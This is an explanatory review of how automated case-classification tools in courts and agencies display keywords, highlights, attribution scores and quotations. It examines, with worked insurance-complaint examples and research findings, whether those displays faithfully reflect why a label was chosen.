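# Showing Keywords and Source Text to Explain Automated Case Classification: What the Evidence Says

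## Sorting cases by machine and showing the words behind the label

Case classification means assigning a case file or text to one or more fixed categories, such as a legal topic, an urgency level or an outcome. Clerks and caseworkers have long done this by hand, reading each incoming petition or complaint and deciding where it goes. Where the volume is high, some courts, agencies and companies now leave the first sort to a program called a classifier. Some classifiers follow rules that staff wrote, such as applying a label when certain expressions occur. Others are statistical models that learned from files people had already labelled. The newest are large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind products such as ChatGPT. These models can pick a category from a written description of the choices.

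*PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021) describes PretorIA, a system the Colombian Constitutional Court built that uses hand-written rules to label the rulings in files on fundamental-rights petitions. The court received more than 620,000 of these files in 2019. Courts in Buenos Aires use ChatGPT to classify employment disputes and draft decisions in them, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*.

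The US federal health-insurance marketplace, for example, receives hundreds of consumer complaints a day through its call centre. Each complaint has to reach the right caseworker or insurer, and a human reviewer needs up to ten minutes to read and categorise one. The Department of Health and Human Services introduced a keyword-based model to replace this manual review in October 2024, according to *Exchange Complaints Review Categorization ML/AI*, an entry in its 2024 inventory of AI uses. By the department's own figure, the model finishes in minutes what took reviewers weeks.

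Counts of such systems are rough. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, has identified 176 digital tools for courts, most of them European, including 51 added in 2025. The Greek Ministry of Justice published a copy of CEPEJ's register as of 19 February 2026. It lists 43 systems under "triaging, allocation and workflow automation", a category that covers more than case classification.

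### What the screen shows

Many classification systems have an explanation interface, the part of the screen meant to show users why a text received its label. For example, someone might write to an insurance marketplace, "My insurer ended my cover in March. I had paid every premium, and now I cannot get my insulin." The classifier might label this complaint "wrongful termination".

The simplest interface shows the source text beside the label, with no words marked. The caseworker reads the complaint and decides whether the label fits. She learns nothing about how the classifier works, but she has everything she needs to judge the case. Unmarked text is therefore the natural baseline, and a more elaborate display has to help caseworkers more than the text alone does.

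Another interface lists matched keywords, here perhaps "ended", "cover" and "premium". If the classifier uses hand-written rules, the list can be an exact record of the words that triggered the label, but it can still be incomplete. The Colombian court's technical team told Saavedra and Upegui that a rule may require one expression to be present and another to be absent, and a list of matched words doesn't include the expression that had to be absent.

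A highlight is a word or passage marked in the source text as important to the label. The strength of the colour often reflects an attribution score, an estimate of how much a word contributed to the label. Methods differ in how they compute this score. In the insulin complaint, "ended my cover" might appear in dark yellow and "premium" in pale. In *Explainable NLLP*, Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues surveyed 40 papers on explaining language technology for law, most of them about classification, and found that highlights usually mark single words and only sometimes whole sentences. This matters to a legal reader because the word "premium" shows only that the topic came up, while "I had paid every premium" is an allegation of fact that she can weigh.

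A language model may show a quotation and a written reason with its label. For example, it might quote "I had paid every premium" and write "The insurer ended the policy although no payment was outstanding." The quotation is a rationale, a passage that a model or a person takes from the text as the reason for a label. A simple search can confirm that the quoted words occur in the complaint, and the caseworker can check the written reason against its facts. Neither check establishes that the model used the quotation or the reason to choose the label.

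### Who looks at it, and what they need to know

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) divides the people who need explanations from explainable AI (XAI) into developers, operators, validators and subjects. In case work, the operator is the caseworker or court clerk, who knows the field well but knows very little about the software. She wants to know whether this label is right for this file. The developer, who knows the software well but not the field, wants to know what the classifier used, because a classifier that gets a label right for a bad reason will get some other file wrong. A validator, such as an auditor or compliance officer, asks whether the office can rely on the classifier over thousands of files and for every group of claimants. The subject, the person whose case it is, typically knows little about either the field or the software and may want to contest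 the result.

One person can hold several of these roles, and a role can also be divided between people. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), an earlier role-based account, separates the operator of a system from the "executor", who makes the decision. In a court, the clerk may see the highlights while the judge sees only the label, or only the pile of files sorted by that label.

The highlights on a single complaint cannot settle the auditor's question, however sensible they look, because they give no error rate. An auditor needs accuracy figures or an explanation of the model's behaviour over many inputs, and Resck and colleagues found few such whole-model explanations in the legal literature. Accuracy figures can also be hard to get. HHS recorded "No documentation is available" on whether staff inside the agency could review performance metrics for the complaints model.

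To contest a result, the complainant needs to know which facts counted against her and what would have changed the outcome. A counterfactual explanation meets the second need by describing a change to the text that would have produced another label. Dhar and colleagues match counterfactuals to operators, validators and subjects, but they match the main techniques for computing attribution scores only to developers and validators. That counts against showing highlights to caseworkers, although they also write that explanations of single cases serve operators and subjects better than explanations of whole models. Their matching is a design judgement, and whether highlights help caseworkers has to be tested by experiment.

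### A right label with the wrong words

Suppose the insulin complaint arrived on a sheet headed "Form T-4", which the call centre uses mostly for terminated policies. A statistical classifier has learned from thousands of old files to apply "wrongful termination" whenever that heading appears, and nothing else in the text affects the label. The screen still highlights "ended my cover" and "I had paid every premium", because a separate component picks out passages like those human reviewers have marked.

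The caseworker looks at the highlights, agrees with the label and moves on. She is right to agree, since the label is correct and the highlighted words are good reasons for it. But the classifier relied on the heading. Deleting the highlighted words would not change the label, but deleting the heading would. The next week, a customer uses the same form to complain about a wrong bill, and the classifier labels that a termination too. The highlights helped the caseworker check the label, but they would have misled anyone trying to find out what the classifier used.

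*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The highlights in the example are plausible but unfaithful. A display that marked only "Form T-4" would look absurd, but it would be faithful and would have alerted the developer to the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a design similar to the example's, in which an add-on component learns from human-written explanations to produce a text about the model's decision. That design does not guarantee faithfulness. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

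Asking lawyers whether a highlight looks sensible measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness, however many of them approve. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests altogether. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that a check on an explanation must be independent, meaning that it could refute the explanation. Deleting the highlighted words and seeing whether the label changes is such a check, because the label may stay the same, which would count against the explanation.

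No test conclusively shows whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary between tasks and models. An explanation can also be partly faithful, as when a highlight marks only two of the five words that mattered.

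Resck and colleagues report that Robbins, and Atkinson and co-authors, argue that an explanation in law should justify the outcome and need not describe the algorithm's inner process. On this view the insulin complaint is not a problem, because the marked words do justify the label. Resck and colleagues reply that legal users need both kinds of explanation, because only an account of the model's process can reveal bias or discrimination. That seems right for developers and auditors, but for a caseworker it depends on how she works. If she reads the whole complaint anyway, the highlights can help her find relevant passages even if they don't reflect how the classifier chose the label. They become risky when she reads only the marked words, or when she concludes that the classifier is sound because the marks look sensible.

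### Trust, reliance and prediction

Trust is the user's belief that the classifier is dependable, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user accepts its labels in practice. Users can have one without the other. A caseworker may accept every label from a classifier she distrusts because she has two hundred files to clear by evening. Another may trust the classifier but check each label because her office requires it. So if highlights raise trust ratings in a study, that does not show whether they change users' decisions.

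Overreliance is accepting the classifier's label when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Any useful measurement has to count both. Suppose a classifier labels 100 complaints and gets 90 right. A caseworker who accepts every label makes ten errors of overreliance. If highlights lead her to correct six of the ten wrong labels but also to overturn eight right ones, her errors of overreliance fall from ten to four, but she ends with 88 correct labels, two fewer than if she had accepted them all.

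Simulatability is how well a person can predict what the classifier will do on a case. To test it, an experimenter shows a participant a new complaint without its label and asks them to guess the classifier's choice. A participant who had seen "ended my cover" highlighted would wrongly expect the billing complaint on Form T-4 to be labelled "billing", while one who had seen the heading highlighted would predict the label correctly. But when the classifier is usually correct, a participant who knows the field can score well by giving the correct category each time, without having learned anything about the classifier. The informative cases are therefore the ones the classifier gets wrong.

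### Insight, or the look of it

One position is that these displays give real insight into a classification. Resck and colleagues describe the hope that explanations in law can help judges decide, lawyers analyse how courts understand a question, developers evaluate their systems, and affected people understand a decision. None of these uses strictly requires a perfect display. There is also some evidence, though thin, that plausible explanations tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two properties in the written reasons of several language models, on both of its datasets. If that held generally, a plausible reason would be modest evidence of a faithful one. However, another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility, the tasks covered general inference and common sense rather than legal files, and the paper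 urges caution because the sample was small.

Critics say that the displays give only the appearance of transparency. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' written reasons lean towards the plausible because developers train the models on human ratings of answers, which may work against faithful accounts of how a model reached its answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that people explain themselves partly to justify and persuade. It argues that a designer who pursues plausibility for its own sake is building for persuasion, and calls this an ethical issue. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can conceal a spurious correlation, such as the Form T-4 heading.

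These positions lead to different predictions. If highlights give insight into the classifier, deleting the marked words should change the label more often than deleting other words from the same text. People who see the highlights should also catch more wrong labels than people who see the plain text, without overturning more right ones, and should better predict the classifier's mistakes. If the highlights only appear to give insight, deleting the marked words should often leave the label unchanged, and people's trust should rise while they catch the same number of mistakes or fewer. The results could also be mixed. A highlight could help a caseworker quickly find the decisive sentence in a correctly labeled file, then make her less likely to read the rest of the next file, where the label is wrong.

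## How the displayed words are chosen

Two screens can mark the same words in the same complaint for different reasons. Suppose someone writes to the insurance marketplace, "My daughter is a minor. Her surgery was denied, so I have filed an appeal." A classifier labels this "urgent health claim", and the screen marks "surgery" and "denied". Depending on the method, the marks mean either that a rule looked for those two words and found them, or only that a language model copied them out after writing the label.

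### Keyword rules

In a rule-based classifier, such as the Colombian court's PretorIA, one rule might apply the label to any text that contains both "surgery" and "denied". Regular expressions, a notation for patterns of characters, make such rules more flexible. For example, the pattern `den(y|ied|ial)` finds "deny", "denied" and "denial". The program records the characters that matched and marks them on the screen.

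The marked words are the ones that satisfied the rule. If the rule requires both words, deleting either one would stop it from applying, but the case might keep its label because another rule can also assign it. To predict the next label, a reader therefore needs the rule itself, including any expression that must be absent.

A rule matches words regardless of their meaning. The example rule matches both "Her surgery was not denied" and "The surgery went well, but you denied my dental bill." Regular expressions work best where texts follow a fixed layout, which complaints in the writer's own words lack. In *Deep Neural Networks for Information Mining from Legal Texts*, Chalkidis (2021) used them to extract the facts from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and calls this usually trivial because the judgments have a specific structure.

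### Linear models

A linear classifier is a statistical model that learns a weight for each word. To classify a new text, it adds up the weights of the words it finds:

$$s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Here $s$ is the score and $n$ is the number of words the classifier looks for. The bias $b$ is the score of a text that contains none of those words. $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ occurs in the text and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of that word. A logistic classifier converts the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $e$ is about 2.718. If the score is positive, the probability is above 0.5 and, in this example, the label applies.

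Suppose the classifier for "urgent health claim" has a bias of −1.0 and four weights: surgery +1.4, denied +0.9, minor +0.7 and appeal −0.5. The complaint contains all four words, so

$$s = -1.0 + 1.4 + 0.9 + 0.7 - 0.5 = 1.5$$

and the probability is 0.82. The screen shows the top two words, "surgery" and "denied".

Both marks are accurate, because each word's contribution to the score is exactly its weight. The other statistical methods cannot offer this without estimation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) observes that developers of linear models regularly check these products of weight and value when they debug a prediction. However, the caseworker sees only two words from the list that a developer would see in full.

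The third word, "minor", added half as much as "surgery", and without it the probability would be 0.69. It may be the word the caseworker most needs to see, because the classifier does not distinguish "minor" meaning a child from "minor" meaning small. A complaint about "minor surgery" would get the same +0.7. The fourth word, "appeal", counted against the label, and without it the probability would rise to 0.88. A caseworker who thinks an appeal makes a claim more pressing would want to know this. The marks also do not show her how much the label depended on the marked words. Without "surgery", the most prominent word, the score would be 0.1 and the probability 0.52, so the label would still apply.

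The word "not" has no weight in this classifier, so if it were the only word added, making the complaint say "Her surgery was not denied", the score would still be 1.5, the probability would still be 0.82, and the screen would mark the same two words. The caseworker naturally reads "surgery" and "denied" together as a statement about what the insurer did, but the classifier only added the two words' weights.

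Developers can fix this fault by giving phrases their own weights. The linear models that Chalkidis used as a baseline counted sequences of one to five words, so "not denied" could have a separate weight from "denied". This makes the sum much longer, so two displayed terms are a smaller part of it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* that when hundreds or thousands of features matter, no user can be expected to understand the prediction, even if they can inspect every weight. The display therefore has to leave some terms out, but the designer decides how many. Adding a line for "all other words" and a second colour for words that counted against the label would show most of what the example hides.

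### Attention weights

A neural network has no single weight for each word. It turns every word into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through layers that mix information from the surrounding words. Many text classifiers of the late 2010s then combined the vectors by a step called attention. In one of the networks Chalkidis built, the formula is

$$h = \sum_t a_t h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at word position $t$ after the mixing, $a_t$ is the attention weight at that position, and $h$ is the vector for the whole text, from which a final layer computes the label. The network calculates the attention weights afresh for each text. They are all positive and add up to 1. An attention display colours each word according to its $a_t$.

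The colour is only guaranteed to show how large a share the vector at that position had in the average, which is not the same as how much the word mattered. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, point out that after the mixing, the vector at one position may carry information from any or all of the other words, so colouring the original text by these weights is misleading. In the example complaint, the vector at "denied" might hold most of what the network took from "surgery" and "not". Attention weights are also never negative, so they could not show that "appeal" counted against the label. In some designs, a word can also affect the output through routes other than attention. Sundararajan and colleagues mention the memory cell and the recurrent state of the networks common at the time.

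A heat map in Chalkidis's thesis shows such a display for a real case. The Court had found a violation of Article 3 of the European Convention, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, after police officers beat the applicant for hours. The network gave high attention to "concussion", "bruises" and "damaged", but also to "Kharkiv", its district police station and the city prosecutor's office, as well as to the opening paragraph, which seems irrelevant. Chalkidis read the place names as a possible sign of bias. He then trained and tested the same type of network on texts with names replaced by general tags, and its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell only from 80.5 to 80.2. This type of network therefore did not need the names to predict well, but the first network may still have used them, because only the second had to learn without them.

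When a text can receive several labels, readers also cannot tell from a single set of attention weights which label a coloured word belongs to. For EU laws with many topic labels, Chalkidis also tried a network with separate attention weights and a separate colour for each label. He found the resulting maps sharper and more intuitive, but had no resources for a formal human evaluation. For court judgments, he switched from colouring words to selecting whole paragraphs because he judged that coloured words were of little practical help to lawyers in such long documents.

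### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the classifier's output changes when one input number changes slightly. For the linear score above, the gradient for each word is its weight. For a neural network, a program computes gradients with the same calculus it uses in training, then multiplies them by the input values to get attribution scores.

This method's weakness is that it measures only the effect of very small changes to the text. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it. A text classifier can behave the same way. If one mention of surgery is enough to bring its score close to the maximum, a second mention changes almost nothing, and a plain gradient display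 may leave the decisive word unmarked.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along a path that starts from an empty input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the classifier's output, for instance the probability of the label. $x$ is the input, the text as numbers, and $x'$ is the baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the $i$-th numbers in each. $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text, and $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the gradient at each point on the straight line between them. In practice a program takes between 20 and 300 steps along this line, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Because each word enters the network as many numbers, the program adds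 up each word's results before it colours the text.

The attribution scores from this procedure are guaranteed to add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline, a property called completeness. In the example, a complaint with none of the four words has a probability of 0.27, and the actual complaint has 0.82. Integrated gradients divides the rise of 0.55 into +0.31 for "surgery", +0.20 for "denied", +0.15 for "minor" and −0.11 for "appeal".

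The division depends on the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend vectors of zeros, while acknowledging that these do not correspond to any valid text. Their reason is that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. They also say that the method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. In a network that handles negation properly, "not" and "denied" would each receive a number, but a reader could not tell from the numbers that one word reverses the other.

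The method can still expose a fault that a developer can act on. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, it identified "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, which is reasonable. It also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to meet certain formal requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meets within a class of attribution methods. The case for the method therefore depends on whether one wants those requirements.

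### LIME and SHAP

Gradients require access to the inside of the model. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs only the ability to run the classifier on new texts. The program makes a large number of copies of the complaint, each with some words deleted at random, and asks the classifier for a probability on each copy. In the example, a copy without "surgery" gets 0.52, one without "denied" gets 0.65, and one without "appeal" gets 0.88. The program then fits a small linear model to these results, giving more weight to the copies that are closest to the original, and the screen marks the words with the largest weights in that small model. The explanation is the solution of

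$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{z,\,z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $x$ is the original text, and $\xi(x)$ is the small model chosen to explain it.
- $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words the copy kept, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all copies.
- $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the copy.
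- $g(z')$ is the small model's estimate of that probability, and $G$ is the set of linear models that $g$ may come from.
- $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ is the weight of the copy. $D$ is a measure of its distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
- $\Omega(g)$ limits the length of the explanation. It is zero if the small model uses at most $K$ words and infinite if it uses more.

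The displayed words carry the largest weights in the small model, which uses at most $K$ words to imitate the classifier on texts close to this one. The imitation may be poor. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the text, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They add that the program can measure how well the small model fits and show this to the user, so a caseworker could at least see when the displayed words come from a poor fit.

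The program deletes words at random, so a second run can rank them differently. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the fitting involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

The most persuasive example of LIME's usefulness involves a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. This is the Form T-4 problem in a real dataset, and the display revealed it. The fault was easy to recognise because the words were plainly irrelevant. If the classifier had relied on a word that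 merely sounds relevant, the same display would have seemed to confirm that the classifier was working properly.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It scores words using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players. The program starts with the average output over all texts, reveals the words of the complaint one at a time and records how the output changes at each step. The change from a word can depend on the order, so its score is the average change over all possible orders. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the output for this complaint and the average output. If the developers change the classifier so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, its score cannot fall. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings can break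 one or both of these guarantees.

For a linear classifier, when words occur independently of one another, the SHAP score is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, where $E[x_i]$ is the average of $x_i$ over all files, here the share of files that contain the word. Subtracting this average can change which words are displayed. Suppose the office handles mostly surgical claims, so that 80% of its files contain "surgery", 10% "denied", 10% "minor" and 20% "appeal".

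| Word | Contribution to the score (weight) | Integrated gradients, on the probability | SHAP, on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| surgery | +1.4 | +0.31 | +0.28 |
| denied | +0.9 | +0.20 | +0.81 |
| minor | +0.7 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| appeal | −0.5 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| Starting point → result | −1.0 → 1.5 | 0.27 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 1.5 |

A screen with room for two words would now show "denied" and "minor", although the classifier, the complaint and the label have not changed. Neither display contains an error. The weights compare the complaint with an empty page, while SHAP compares it with the office's usual mail, in which "surgery" is common. A caseworker cannot know which comparison she is looking at unless the screen is labelled. SHAP also scores words that are usually present but missing from this complaint, and highlighting cannot show those because they are not in the text.

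Two well-founded methods can disagree even when both use an empty text as the starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. A classifier could work the same way, scoring a text by the smaller of its counts for "surgery" and "denied". If a text contained "surgery" once and "denied" three times, integrated gradients would give all the credit to "surgery", while the Shapley method would give half to each word. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective, which seems fair.

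Exact SHAP scores also take a lot of computation. A complaint of 30 different words has more than a billion combinations of present and absent words, so programs use a sample of them. Programs also have to fill in the absent words, and a common simplification is to treat words as independent, even though words like "surgery" and "hospital" tend to appear together in real complaints.

### Selecting a passage before classifying

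All the methods since the keyword rules try to work out afterwards which words mattered. Another design restricts what the classifier can read. A selector picks out part of the text, and a predictor assigns the label from that part alone. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) writes the standard version as $Z = M \odot X$, where $X$ is the sequence of words, $M$ is a mask with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop, $\odot$ means multiplying position by position, and $Z$ is the passage that remains. Developers usually add penalties during training to keep the passage short and unbroken.

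In this standard version the two components learn together, which makes training unstable. Jain and colleagues separated them in a system called FRESH. A first model learns to predict the label from whole texts and supplies importance scores for the words, for instance from attention or gradients. The system then keeps either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous stretch, and a new classifier learns to predict the label from these snippets alone. The scores need not faithfully reflect how the first model makes its predictions, because the new classifier assigns the final label.

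This design guarantees that if the screen shows the whole selected passage, no word outside it reached the predictor. In legal work, the selected unit can be larger than a word. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), Chalkidis and colleagues had a model select paragraphs from human rights cases and predict from them which articles of the Convention the applicants had invoked. Paragraphs are easier for a lawyer to interpret than scattered words.

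But the selector has read the whole file, so its choice of words can reveal the label to the predictor. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that classifies the text first, then passes on the first word if the answer is positive and the first two if it is negative. The predictor can get the label right just by counting the words. The user sees everything the predictor used, but those words don't explain the classification. A selector that passed on the three most positive or most negative words, depending on its own classification, would look reasonable but be just as uninformative. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes the same problem as "select, then predict" turning into "predict, select, predict".

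In the Form T-4 example, the selector could pass on "ended my cover" whenever the heading was present and an account number whenever it was absent. The predictor would use only "ended my cover", as stated on the screen, but the heading would still have decided the label. Training the components separately does not rule this out, because FRESH's importance scores come from a model that learned to predict the label from the full text. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations* suggests that the selector should be a true summariser with no access to the classification task. This would prevent the problem, but the summariser might leave out information the predictor needs.

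Zheng and colleagues also tested how stable the selection is. They trained two such models on sentences from film reviews and swapped single words for synonyms, such as "story" for "narrative". Among swaps that left the label unchanged, roughly 30% changed which words were selected. In the more accurate model, over 70% of these changes affected words other than the swapped one. A caseworker comparing two nearly identical complaints could see different passages marked and look for a reason that does not exist.

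### A label with a quotation

When a user asks a large language model for a label and a supporting quotation, the model generates both one piece at a time, as it does any other text. This process does not guarantee that the quotation matches the source.

A program can check afterwards whether a quotation appears in the source. The strictest test looks for it character by character. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also accepts quotations that differ only in capitals, minor symbols or formatting, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. When *VetScore* (2026) examined answers to veterinary questions, 80% of GPT-5.4's excerpts matched the source exactly, and 93% matched once the check allowed for ellipses. The exact-match rate was 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% for Mistral Small 4, a small model. Most of the excerpts that failed had formatting differences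 or were fair paraphrases, but a minority were invented.

A looser check accepts more good quotations but also some bad ones. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging how new a research paper is, compares quotation and source piece by piece and accepts a quotation whose matching score exceeds 0.6. Such a check could pass "surgery was denied" as a quotation from "surgery was not denied", because every quoted word appears in the source in the same order. A rule that allows any ellipsis would accept "surgery was … denied". For case files, where one word can reverse an allegation, the strict test seems safer, with the full sentence shown on screen. *OpenNovelty* withdraws a finding that one paper anticipates another if no verified quotation supports it. This practice is worth copying, and a court or agency could send a file to manual sorting when the quotation fails the check.

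Even an exact quotation may not support what the model claims. Zhang and colleagues gave fourteen models 222 synthetic clinical questions with passages from medical guidelines, and asked for a verbatim quotation after every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98.0% of its claims, but another language model, acting as judge, rated only 37.1% as fully supported. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 75.6%. In most of the remaining cases, the quotation supported only part of the claim. Better quotations were often available. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for them, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. Assigning one label to a complaint is a different task from answering medical questions, and a short label makes fewer claims that need support. Still, a green tick beside a quotation should indicate only that the quoted words appear in the file.

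Searching the source cannot show whether the quotation led to the label. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases. Under the paper's definition, a citation is faithful only if the source was among the documents the model received, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In the paper's experiment, on models now two years old, up to 57% of citations did not meet the causal condition.

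The same ambiguity arises with the insurance complaint. A model might return "urgent health claim" with the quotation "Her surgery was denied". The quotation is in the file and supports the label, but the label may have depended on the word "minor", a heading, or the angry tone of a longer letter. The order of the output gives a partial clue. If the model writes the label first, the quotation cannot have influenced it, though the passage it comes from may have. If the quotation comes first, it can influence the label, but so can the rest of the complaint. To find out whether the quoted passage mattered, someone has to delete the sentence or insert "not", then run the model again and see whether the label changes.

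Developers can also try to train models to explain themselves better, but they lack true explanations to train on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore used an attribution method to find influential words in classification tasks and built training examples around those words. A model trained this way learns to name the words the attribution method would pick, so the quality of its explanations depends on the quality of that method. There is some evidence that models' ordinary explanations already carry information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they helped other language models predict what the explaining model would do. That result concerns explanations in general and does not guarantee that a particular quotation from a particular file explains the model's decision.

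An office that wants a firmer link between the displayed passage and the label can use the select-then-classify design. It asks the model for the relevant passage in one call, then asks for the label in a fresh call that contains only that passage, so the heading and tone of the rest of the letter are not available to the second call. The model still processes the whole letter in the first call, and the office cannot see why it selected that passage.

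## Tests on classifiers: did the displayed words produce the label?

### Deleting the marked words, or keeping only them

Anyone who can run a classifier can test its highlights by deleting the marked words and classifying the text again. For the complaint about the daughter's surgery, the linear classifier gave "urgent health claim" a probability of 0.82, and the screen marked "surgery" and "denied". Without those two words, the score is −1.0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.8, and the probability falls to 0.31. The reverse test keeps only the marked words, which gives a score of −1.0 + 1.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and a probability of 0.79, close to the 0.82 for the whole complaint.

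DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, call the first fall in probability comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x$ is the full text, $r$ is the marked words, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without them. $m(\cdot)_j$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $j$, the label it assigned to the full text. In the example, comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.31 = 0.51 and sufficiency is 0.82 − 0.79 = 0.03. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means that the words were sufficient. The value can even be negative. If the screen also marked "minor", the label would get a probability of 0.88 from the three marked words alone, more than from the whole complaint, because "appeal"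 would no longer count against it.

The plausible highlights on the Form T-4 complaint would fail both tests, because that classifier responds only to the heading.

A highlight on a word that the classifier used can still fail one of the tests. Suppose a network applies the label when it finds either "surgery" or "operation", and a complaint contains both. If the screen marks only "surgery", comprehensiveness is close to zero, because removing that word leaves "operation" in the text. Sufficiency is also close to zero, but for this test that is a good result, because "surgery" alone is enough for the label. A tester therefore needs both figures.

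The tests also favour some methods over others. For the office that handles mostly surgical claims, SHAP marked "denied" and "minor" instead. That pair has a comprehensiveness of 0.34 and a sufficiency of 0.17, both worse than the scores for "surgery" and "denied", because SHAP compares the complaint with the office's usual mail, while the deletion test compares it with a text that lacks the words.

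### Texts that nobody would write

Deleting the two marked words leaves "My daughter is a minor. Her was, so I have filed an appeal." The broken grammar does not affect the linear classifier, which only adds up weights. But a neural network is trained on whole sentences, and its training data may contain nothing like this text. Its probability for the label might fall because the deleted words were a reason for the label, or because the sentence is now ungrammatical. This is the main objection to deletion tests, and researchers have answered it in several ways.

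To test whether the effect comes from general damage to the text, researchers can delete random words as well and compare. In a film-review task, DeYoung and colleagues found an average comprehensiveness (the drop in the label's predicted probability after deletion) of 0.058 for random words and 0.187 for the words that LIME ranked highest. Keeping only random words lowered that probability by 0.330, against 0.093 for LIME's words. General damage therefore cannot easily account for the whole effect. The comparison is imperfect because many random picks are words like "the", and losing one of those may harm a sentence less than losing its main verb.

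Another approach, which Hooker and colleagues used on images in 2019, is to remove the pixels marked as important from the training images too and retrain the classifier, so that it has learned from images with gaps. A developer could do the same with words in texts. DeYoung and colleagues describe their measure as similar in concept, except that they reuse the existing model. Retraining makes the gaps familiar, but it tests a different classifier. If the developer removes "surgery" from every training file, the new classifier may learn to rely on "hospital" instead and still be accurate, even if the original relied on "surgery".

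A developer can also train the classifier to handle gaps in the text. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg start with a network that has already learned to fill in hidden words, then include randomly highlighted texts when they train it for the task. This helps only if the developer plans the tests before deploying the classifier.

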